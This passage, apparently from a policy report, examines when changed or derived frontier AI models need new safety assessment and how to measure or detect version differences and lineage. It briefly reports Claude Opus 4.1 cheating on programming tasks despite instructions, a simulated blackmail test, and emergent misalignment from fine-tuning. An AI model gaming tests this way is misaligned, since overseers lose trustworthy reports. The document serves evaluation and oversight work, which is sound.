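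OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that rule, a version would need a record earlier, during training and before deployment.

### Testing a version to find out whether to test it

Ability-based cutoffs are circular. A developer has to test a version to know whether it exceeds the cutoff, but evaluators normally test only the versions that someone has already picked out. If nobody picks out a fine-tune, it has no score, and the missing score then looks like a reason not to record it. Testing every version properly is impossible, because the example family alone has 1,370 files and Anthropic's earlier policy aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month.

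To compare the possible solutions, suppose the example developer has an automated test of hacking skill, scored from 0 to 100, and considers a score of 70 dangerous. The last pretraining checkpoint scores 20, and each of the 40 reinforcement learning snapshots scores one point more than the one before, so the last scores 60. Real gains would probably come faster at first, but equal gains keep the arithmetic simple.

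The most obvious way to avoid fully assessing every changed version is to screen each one with quick tests. OpenAI adopted "scalable" evaluations because it was releasing improved models more often, and it supplements them with periodic deeper tests. Staff run an automated suite on a new model and check whether its scores reach warning thresholds set in advance. Scores below a threshold help rule out a dangerous ability. Evaluators use higher scores only to decide where to test further, so they reserve the full assessment for the few versions that fail the screen.

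A low score can also mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Because tests can miss abilities, OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. The screening level therefore has to leave a margin for missed abilities, and evaluators should run the screen on a helpful-only version.

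Forecasts fill the gap between tests. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. The company sets them low enough that a model which passes a test should not reach a critical capability level, its name for a danger threshold, before the next one. The calculation is simple:

alert level = danger threshold − expected gain before the next test − margin for error

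If the example developer tests every tenth snapshot, it should expect a gain of 10 points between tests. If it allows another 10 points for weak testing, the alert level is 70 − 10 − 10 = 50. This forecast will be wrong if training speeds up, so evaluators have to compare the forecast with each new result.

The third option is to let a derivative inherit its parent's level until someone shows otherwise. A fine-tune of the last snapshot would start with a score of 60 without being tested. This is safe when the parent is rated dangerous, because a mistake only adds unnecessary paperwork and security. It is much riskier when the parent's result is reassuring. A fine-tune for finding software flaws might score 72 although its parent scored 60, and experiments on emergent misalignment found that a few thousand examples can make a well-behaved model misaligned. The parent's score is best treated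 as the minimum the derivative can do, and any training aimed at a dangerous skill or at the safeguards should lead to a new test.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the most precise published rule for when a changed model needed a new assessment. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It was if either of two conditions held:

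- the model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, by an amount equal to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated

If neither held, no further testing was necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order it.

Effective compute combines the number of operations used in training with improvements in training methods. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have if trained with K times as much compute, its effective compute has risen by a factor of K. This is close to the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues estimated for techniques applied after pretraining. When a test score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in training compute, the factor is

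K = 10^(gain in score ÷ b)

If b is 20, a fourfold increase corresponds to a gain of 12 points, because 10^(12 ÷ 20) is about 4.

The measure can trigger a new assessment well before a developer has used four times as many operations. Suppose the example developer's previous model took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. If its methods haven't changed, the new family reaches the fourfold mark only at the end of pretraining, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If better methods make each operation twice as productive, the family reaches that mark at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around the 60th of the 120 checkpoints.

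This rule works badly for reinforcement learning. On the hacking test, with b at 20, the example model would pass a fourfold gain at the 12th snapshot, when reinforcement learning had used compute equal to 7.5% of that used in pretraining. But Anthropic defined effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model, and planned to track it during pretraining. It measured later improvements by calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. On that reading, a two-month run of reinforcement learning could triple the model's score without meeting either condition.

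The six-month limit catches improvements that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts and tools. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the limit from three months after finishing one round of evaluations three days late, because it believed the shorter interval led to rushed and lower-quality testing. A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and should have committed to a full assessment at least that often. An Anthropic employee replied that they didn't understand the objection. The objection is valid but minor, because a deadline works only if someone checks whether it has passed, and a registry can use software to do that.

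OpenAI and Google DeepMind had triggers of the same type, with different numbers.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months |

On the example developer's test, 2× would be a gain of 6 points, 4× would be 12, and 6× would be nearly 16. None of the three companies supported its chosen multiple with evidence of how much a model can change within it, and all three have since dropped those multiples.

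One good provision in Anthropic's rule applied when an assessment found a model just below a danger threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer could then limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Shrinking the margin as a model approaches the threshold is better than keeping it fixed, because a small gain matters more at that point.

### Claude Opus 4.1

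Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new model met neither of the conditions that would have required new evaluations under the company's policy. Anthropic still ran a reduced set of automated tests, but left out trials with human participants, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful behaviour), and new pre-release testing by government partners. It considered the outside assessments of Opus 4 still relevant to the new model and kept the same ASL-3 safeguards.

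The results mostly bear out the decision. The differences were small and went in both directions.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Second long virology task, score from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speedup on a code optimisation task | 72.65× | 58.47× |
| Harmless responses to prohibited requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |
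| Cheating on programming tasks prone to it | 9% | 12% |

The new model also cooperated about 25% less often with egregious misuse in simulated conversations. A rule about capability would not have detected this improvement, which Anthropic found only because it ran tests that its policy allowed it to skip.

A parent's published score can be wrong, so a version that inherits it may inherit an error. The addendum reports that Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time on a set of impossible programming tasks, despite instructions not to cheat. Anthropic's original card had put Opus 4 at 5%, which would have made the new model appear to cheat more than three times as often. Anthropic then found an error in the original figure and corrected it to 19%. Evaluators who compare a new version with an old one should therefore run both through the same test instead of copying the old figure from its entry.

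Anthropic ran a simulated blackmail test on models from training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. That is probably a reasonable shortcut, but the score belongs in the entry for the weights that were tested, with a link from the released version's entry.

### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and organised it around risk reports, which cover all its publicly deployed models at once. The fourfold increase and the six-month limit now appear only in the changelog. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In between, it has to publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

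- it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public
- it determines that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has analysed, in which case it has 30 days

These rules are relative, like the old ones, but they set no numerical threshold. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. This avoids the false precision of effective compute and lets the company react to any kind of evidence, including bad behaviour that no capability test measures. It also makes the rules much harder for outsiders to check. Under the old text, they could at least have asked Anthropic for its estimate of effective compute.

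The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own determination, not on the first day of internal use. If nobody reviews an internal fork, the 30 days never start. A registry can close this gap by recording when each version went into use and when somebody last considered whether it was significantly riskier.

The policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Delaney and colleagues proposed a similar approach for reports to regulators.

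### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, some important agents for internal use, and existing models whose deployment conditions change significantly, for instance because OpenAI releases the weights. It covers incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly.

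This saves OpenAI from running every evaluation on every small update. But it also brings back the circular problem, because OpenAI can't know that an update improved unexpectedly until someone measures it. The rule therefore works only if OpenAI screens all its updates and distilled models with quick tests. OpenAI gives a good reason to do this in the introduction to the same framework, where it notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. The word "unexpectedly" is odd in any case. If engineers distil a model and expect it to be far better than the last small model, the increase is just as dangerous as one they didn't predict.

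In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal. Its September guidelines on reinforcement learning are an early sign of the rewrite's direction. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still working on a framework to codify them, so the 2025 text remains the best guide to how it treats updates and distilled models.

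Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold rule in February 2025. Since then, it has promised to test its most powerful models regularly and to adjust the frequency if progress becomes too fast for its alert thresholds. In September 2025 it expanded its safety reviews, which had covered only public launches, to include large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This rule combines an absolute cutoff with a use-based one, since a model must both reach the threshold and be widely used. That keeps the number of reviews low, but a registry that copied the rule would omit a dangerous model in narrow use.

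### Legal tests for a changed model

Lawmakers also set rules for when a changed model counts as new, but mostly to determine when a developer has to publish or submit something new.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a test for versions. It lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication, and the signatory must know it well. Four things then have to be true of the new model:

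- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error
- no known difference in its design, abilities, behavioural tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk
- the signatory has no other reason to think that the risk is higher

Signatories may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. A model that passes can avoid some of the chapter's more expensive requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders.

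The new version inherits its reference model's clean result only after a lightweight test and a comparison of how the two were made. On scores alone, Opus 4.1 would nearly qualify as similarly safe to Opus 4. It solved two more hacking challenges, which is probably a minor gain, but the signatory would have to explain why its slightly higher rate of cheating on programming tasks doesn't matter. Because the test is applied to one risk at a time, a version could be similarly safe for biological weapons but still need a full assessment for hacking. A registry that supports this test therefore needs a field for each risk, with the name of the reference model.

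The Code has a broader trigger for a model already on the market. A signatory must update its model report when it has reason to believe something has materially undermined its argument that the risks are acceptable. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing power during use, a material change in how people use it, and serious incidents involving it or a similar model. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market. It must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions for models that haven't changed or are similarly safe or safer.

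California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that term, so developers decide what qualifies. Large developers must publish their criteria, which at least lets outsiders hold them to those criteria. Two companies could still legally reach opposite conclusions about whether the same change to the same model requires a new report.

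The law is more exact about which models it covers. It counts the compute of the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. At 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the example family is below California's limit of 10²⁶, so neither its first release nor any modified version needs a report. Another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would put the total over the limit.

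The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely, so it too relies on the concept of a substantially modified version without setting a numerical test for one.

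California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that compute limit, the copy would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would still have had duties concerning the harm it might cause. For a model right at the 10²⁶ threshold, the limit was 30% of the original compute, close to the one-third that the European Commission chose a year later. Because the limit was a fixed amount, it would have been only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

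The legal texts, like the developers' policies, moved from relying on compute to relying on judgement. But a registry keeper can't program software to recognise a "material" or "substantial" change. The practical solution is for the company to write its own screening rules and have a person make the legal decision about the few versions those rules flag.

### Three cutoffs on the example family

The three kinds of cutoff give very different lists for the example family. The absolute cutoff is the alert level of 50 on the hacking test. The relative cutoff is a gain of at least 10 points over the last assessed version, starting from an assessment of the last pretraining checkpoint. The use-based cutoff covers every version that an employee or customer uses for work other than evaluations.

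The remaining numbers are also invented. Among the derivatives, 150 fine-tunes, 800 adapters, both merges and four of the six quantised copies descend from snapshots that score at least 50, and they all inherit their parents' level. The two distilled models score below 50. One fine-tune, trained to find software flaws, scores 72.

| Kind of weight file | Files | Absolute | Relative | Use-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
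| Pretraining checkpoints | 120 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning snapshots | 40 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Fine-tunes | 200 | 150 | 1 | 40 |
| Adapters | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 88 |
| Distilled models | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Merges | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantised copies | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total entries** | **1,370** | **967** | **6** | **137** |

The absolute cutoff produces by far the longest list, because once a snapshot exceeds the cutoff, so does everything made from it. If each entry takes two hours to create and four hours a year to maintain, the 967 entries would take 1,934 hours to create and 3,868 hours a year to maintain, which is about two full-time jobs. Security staff can use the list to see which files to guard, but most of its entries contain only the parent's score.

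Under the relative cutoff, the list includes the 10th, 20th, 30th and 40th snapshots, the last pretraining checkpoint, and the fine-tune for finding flaws. Test results would be most informative for these versions. But the list omits the versions between them, even though an employee may be using the 35th snapshot.

The use-based cutoff gives a manageable list that matches what people are running, but it leaves out eight of the 11 snapshots that score at least 50.

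The helpful-only fine-tune is the hardest case. A thief would probably want it more than any other file in the family, but most of the cutoffs exclude it. Suppose only evaluators use it, and it scores 62, two points more than its parent, because it no longer refuses some of the tasks. The relative cutoff excludes it because the gain is too small, and the use-based cutoff excludes it because evaluations don't count as use. Only the absolute cutoff includes it, as one of 150 fine-tunes that look alike in the records.

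Combining the cutoffs makes more sense than choosing between them. The 137 versions in use get full entries. So do the eight unused snapshots at or above 50, the three versions that qualify only under the relative cutoff, and the helpful-only fine-tune, because its training changed the safeguards. That makes 149 entries, which take 298 hours to create and 596 hours a year to maintain. More than 800 unused derivatives of the strongest snapshots still need protection, but software can enter their inherited level in the file record.

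The relative cutoff determines when an existing entry must be tested again. The fine-tune for finding flaws scored 72, which is already over the danger threshold. Under a fixed margin of 10 points, it gets a new assessment if more training raises its score to 82, but not if it only reaches 76. For versions already over the threshold, the developer would do better to halve the margin, so that this fine-tune would be reassessed at 77.

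## Measuring how far two versions differ

A cutoff on a single test, such as the example developer's hacking test, reflects only one kind of change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, looked for a way to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed overall. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 as one of six by outside experts, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

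Pacchiardi and colleagues write that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of when a modified model counts as a new one. They propose treating a change in behaviour as one relevant consideration. On that view, storing the weights in another format or running them on different chips can't produce a new model if the outputs stay the same. Better prompts and tools may improve results, but they belong to the system around the model. Fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge) can all change the model itself.

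Their main example is a developer that builds a new version from its own earlier model. The Commission's guidelines had settled that case three months earlier by treating both versions as one model, so the measures have no legal role there. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), it is still uncertain under the AI Act how much another company must change a model to create a new one. The measures have a more practical use for a registry keeper, who can use them to decide whether one version's test results still hold for another.

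### Distance between capability profiles

A capability profile lists a model's ability levels in several broad domains. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study from the Joint Research Centre, chose these four from a list of 14 and measures them with a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

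First, a language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each of more than 16,000 test questions demands in each domain. Evaluators then put the questions to the model under study and calculate its success rate at each level of demand. To measure one domain, they discard any question that demands more in another domain than in that one, because the model could fail it for a different reason. The model's ability in a domain is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

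This scale, unlike an average benchmark score, stays the same when evaluators replace the questions. It also helps predict how the model will do on new tasks. Given one task that the model solves and one that it fails, the predictions usually rank the two correctly at least 85% of the time.

The distance between two profiles can be calculated in several ways. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all domains, and the L∞ distance is the largest single difference:

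L1 = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

L∞ = the largest of |a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|, |a₃ − b₃| and |a₄ − b₄|

where a and b are the two models' levels. Suppose evaluators profile the last reinforcement learning snapshot of the example family and two fine-tunes made from it, one for finding software flaws and one for customer service.

| Version | Attention | Comprehension | Learning | Reasoning | L1 | L∞ |
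|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last snapshot | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Flaw-finding fine-tune | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Customer-service fine-tune | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The flaw-finding fine-tune is one level stronger in reasoning and unchanged in the other domains. This is a large gain, since the companion study suggests calibrating the levels so that about 1 person in 10,000 could solve a task at level 4 and 1 in 100,000 a task at level 5. The customer-service fine-tune, which has changed slightly in every domain, is still further away by the L1 distance, but the flaw-finding fine-tune is further away by the L∞ distance.

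Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every domain and adds up over successive changes. If one round of fine-tuning raises reasoning by 0.6 and the next raises comprehension by 0.6, the L1 distance from the original is 1.2, while the L∞ distance is still 0.6. L1 is therefore better at catching a series of small changes, as in Kwon and Casper's example of daily fine-tuning, unless the changes cancel out. If the second round instead lowers reasoning by 0.6, the distance from the original is zero, however much the weights have changed.

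L1 also adds up measurement errors. If two test runs on the same weights differ by 0.1 in every domain, the L1 distance between them is 0.4 with four domains and 1.4 with all 14, which is more than the real gain of the flaw-finding fine-tune. An evaluator who cares about one dangerous ability should probably also look at L∞, or at the four differences themselves, which the version entry can include.

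A more serious limitation is that none of the four domains is hacking or biology. The flaw-finding fine-tune scored 12 points more than its parent on the hacking test, but if it mostly gained knowledge of common software flaws, its profile might hardly change. The scale is also uncertain at its upper end, where frontier models presumably score. To confirm that 1 person in 100,000 can solve a task, researchers would have to test roughly 100,000 people, so the companion study extrapolates instead.

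### Agreement on individual answers

The other direct measure compares the two models question by question. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often even when they are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time give the same answer to at least 81% of questions, while two that are right half the time may agree on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

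CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often. The maximum is 1.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and a third of the time they pick the same one of the three wrong options, which adds 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.653. If the models actually give the same answer to 80% of the questions,

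CAPA = (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42

A fine-tune that agreed with its parent on 95% of the questions would score 0.86.

CAPA also accounts for whether two models make the same mistakes. Suppose both models answer the same 80 questions out of 100 correctly and pick different wrong options on the other 20. Error consistency, an older measure that only checks whether both are right or both are wrong, gives them a perfect 1, while CAPA gives them 0.42.

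In its full form, CAPA uses the probabilities each model assigns to every option. If one model is 51% sure of an answer and the other 49%, it treats them as nearly identical, even if their top choices differ. But using probabilities also means that a model may not score 1 against an exact copy of itself. If it gives the right option a probability of 80% on every question and splits the rest evenly among the three wrong options, its observed agreement with its copy is 0.8² + 3 × 0.067² = 0.653. That equals chance agreement, so CAPA is 0. Evaluators should therefore calculate the parent's score against itself first, then measure how far the new version falls below that. They can also count only the top choices, which Goel and colleagues allow when probabilities are unavailable, though this discards some information.

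The two measures can disagree. Two models may solve the same share of questions at every difficulty level but not the same questions, so their profiles match while their answers differ. Or a new version may answer exactly as before up to some level and then solve many more of the hardest questions, so its profile rises even though few of its answers have changed.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think profiles are better for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because the AI Act defines such models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and comparing answers across that range would take a huge selection of benchmarks. This reasoning suits a regulator better than an evaluator who wants to know whether a parent model's result on hacking still holds for its fine-tune. That evaluator would learn more from a few hundred questions about hacking than from a broad profile.

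Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others and found that graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the sibling scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after they controlled for accuracy. A developer that uses one version to grade another from the same family may therefore get inflated scores, and the lineage record shows where this could have happened.

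### Changes in propensity

A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or taking risks. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. Emergent misalignment is an example. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile, but leave the details to future work.

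Three of them worked on a follow-up, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More ability always helps with a task, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious model loses money by taking the $10, and a reckless one by going for the $500. Each task therefore has a band of suitable levels, and the chance of success has the form

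chance of success ∝ σ(a × (θ − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − θ))

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A language model estimates the limits for each task, and evaluators then find the value of θ that best fits the model's successes and failures.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models in either direction on four tendencies and could measure the size of each shift. The tendencies were a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, extraversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on another, and combining tendencies with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. However, they made most of their test questions easy so that ability wouldn't affect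 the results. None of the four tendencies involves deception or sabotage, so a developer would have to build and check its own scales for the tendencies that worry it most.

### Proxies and the protocol for checking them

Because direct tests take time, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that engineers can measure from the modification itself: its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and its strength, such as the number of parameters changed. All of these apply to fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning. Quantisation involves no meaningful compute or data, so the only usable proxy is its strength, for example the number of bits left per weight. Under a rule based on compute alone, a heavily quantised copy would count as unchanged.

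A proxy is useful only if it predicts behaviour, and nobody can know this without experiments. The study sets out a protocol for one method of modification at a time:

1. List the quantities that describe the method.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profile before and after.
5. If one or more of the quantities predict the distance well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for the proxy.

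To measure how quantisation affects ability, researchers might compress GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. If staff could reliably predict the loss of ability from the number of bits, they could apply the parent model's test results to an 8-bit copy and test only the 4-bit ones. Because these models are small and old, a frontier developer would have to repeat the experiment on its own models.

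Pacchiardi and colleagues did not run the protocol. They expect each method to need its own experiments, because an adapter takes much less compute to train than a full fine-tune. They add that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on its purpose. They doubt that developers will soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. The Commission's one-third criterion is also a proxy.

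The study sets no threshold for any of its measures, because the choice depends on policy and law and because the study lacked data on how many modified models each possible threshold would count as new. A registry keeper still needs a threshold, and one way to set it is to profile the same weights several times and treat the largest distance between runs as noise. Staff can then measure a few pairs of versions that everyone in the company already considers different, such as the last pretraining checkpoint and the last snapshot, and put the threshold between the noise and the distances for those pairs. If the noise overlaps with those distances, the test is too crude for this purpose.

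### Finding derivatives that nobody declared

Some files have no recorded parent, perhaps because an employee saved them with a private script. A developer may also suspect that an outside company's model is a copy of its own. Researchers can often infer which models are related, and sometimes which is the parent, but they can't reconstruct a full lineage.

The most reliable tests compare weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that shuffling a network's hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change its outputs. Ordinary training doesn't shuffle them, so two models that started from the same random weights still match neuron by neuron. The test compares how well two models match in their actual order and after random shuffles. Unrelated models match no better in their actual order.

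Among 21 models with the same architecture, this test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of those models had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of its parent's original amount, so the test detected the relationship even after a modification that exceeded the one-third limit.

Someone hiding a copy can defeat the test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test, which first pairs up units that respond similarly to the same inputs. It works even if the copier has changed the architecture or retrained whole layers, and it can identify which layers the copier reused. Unlike the simpler test, it doesn't provide an exact error rate. Neither test can detect distillation into a fresh network, because the student's weights start from different random values.

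These tests can show that two models are related, but they don't identify the parent. In the example family, they would link every full weight file to every other, except perhaps the two distilled models. To place a file within the family, staff can measure the distance between its weights and those of the other files. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that this distance tends to grow with the number of steps between two models in the family tree. The paper also gives a way to infer from the weights which model in each step came first. Inside a company, file dates are usually a simpler way to tell, although copying a file can reset its date.

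When the suspect model is available only through an API, auditors have to work from its outputs. No fixed rate of matching answers proves parentage, because the rate depends on how heavily someone fine-tuned the model, and unrelated models also match sometimes. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent more often than any of several models known to be unrelated does. However, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) argues that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable. They may become less reliable, because Goel and colleagues found that different developers' models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

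Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use the original model's mistakes to build a better test. They look for multiple-choice questions that the original consistently answers with a mistake an unrelated model rarely makes. They then put 40 of these to the suspected derivative, with the options in four different orders. In one comparison, a derivative chose the same option as the original on 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model did so on 21. On the selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

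Across 770 pairs of public models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods did much worse, some little better than guessing, mainly because the two models in a pair often received their questions in different formats. When every model received the same plain format, the best older method ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters and did not test deliberate attempts to evade detection. Their "distilled" models were fine-tunes of the source trained on another model's outputs, so the results don't show whether Stemma can trace a student to its teacher.

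A 1% error rate can also make most accusations false when few of the scanned models are related to the company's. Suppose an auditor scans 2,000 public models, of which 10 descend from the company's own. The auditor would find about nine of the 10 but would also flag about 20 unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the only basis for a claim.

Identifying a model's exact parent without the weights is even harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) does this using the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its descendants inherit part of that increase. If one model shows the increase only for mathematics examples and another shows it for both mathematics and translation examples, the first is probably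 an ancestor of the second.

The tests covered 25 small family trees with seven or nine models each. The main method found the right parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples, and 56% when it had only similar ones. Guessing that every model came straight from the base was right 32% of the time. On one set of trees, without the training examples, the method did worse than that guess. It also assumes that nobody merged any models and that no intermediate model is missing. A company that deletes old checkpoints can't rely on the second assumption. Linking the models with the closest weights recovered every connection in every tree, but didn't show which model was the parent.

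### Choosing a measure

Each measure suits a different question and has its own way of being wrong.

| What the auditor wants to know | Measure | Wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Has the version changed across a wide range of tasks? | Distance between capability profiles | "Unchanged" after a gain in a narrow skill |
| Do the parent's results on one danger still hold? | CAPA on questions about that danger | "Different" when the model is merely unsure of its answers |
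| Has the version's behaviour changed? | Propensity tests | "Unchanged" when no test covers the tendency |
| Which files should evaluators test first? | Proxies such as data and compute | "Minor" for a short fine-tune that removes safeguards |
| Does an unrecorded file belong to the family? | Test on weights | "Unrelated" for a distilled student |
| Which file is its parent? | Distance between weights, with dates | A sibling, when staff have deleted the real parent |
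| Is an outside company's model a copy? | Test on outputs | "Copy" for an unrelated model |

The direct measures require too many answers to use on most files. Asking the 149 versions with full entries all 16,000 questions would take about 2.4 million answers, and asking all 1,370 files would take 22 million. Evaluators could use a shorter set of questions for routine checks and the full set for versions about to go into wide use.

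When staff find a full set of weights with no recorded parent, they can first test whether it is related to the last pretraining checkpoint. If it is, they measure its distance from the recorded checkpoints and fine-tunes and enter the nearest older one as the probable parent, marked as inferred rather than recorded at the time. They then compare the two models' answers before relying on any of the parent's test results.

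This procedure doesn't work on an adapter file alone, because the file doesn't contain its base model's weights. Most files in the example family are adapters, and for them there is no good substitute for recording the parent when saving the file.

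## Deciding which training checkpoints to record

Comparing two versions takes hundreds or thousands of answers, so a registry keeper needs rules that require less testing for the 160 checkpoints that the example developer saved during training. Under the combined cutoffs, 14 of them already have full entries: the last pretraining checkpoint and 13 reinforcement learning snapshots. The other 146 do not, mostly because nobody has tested or used them.

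### Why developers save checkpoints

Hardware failure is the main reason. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. After each interruption, engineers restart from the last saved copy and lose whatever the chips have done since. But saving also takes time. A formula that John Young published in 1974 balances the two losses:

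best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes one minute and a failure comes every 186 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes. A 90-day run would then produce about 6,700 copies. Training software usually overwrites these recovery copies soon afterwards. In the example family, the developer kept 120 copies, or one every 18 hours if the run lasted 90 days. A registry can leave out recovery copies that last only a few hours, provided security staff guard the disks that hold them. Any copy that lasts longer needs a file record.

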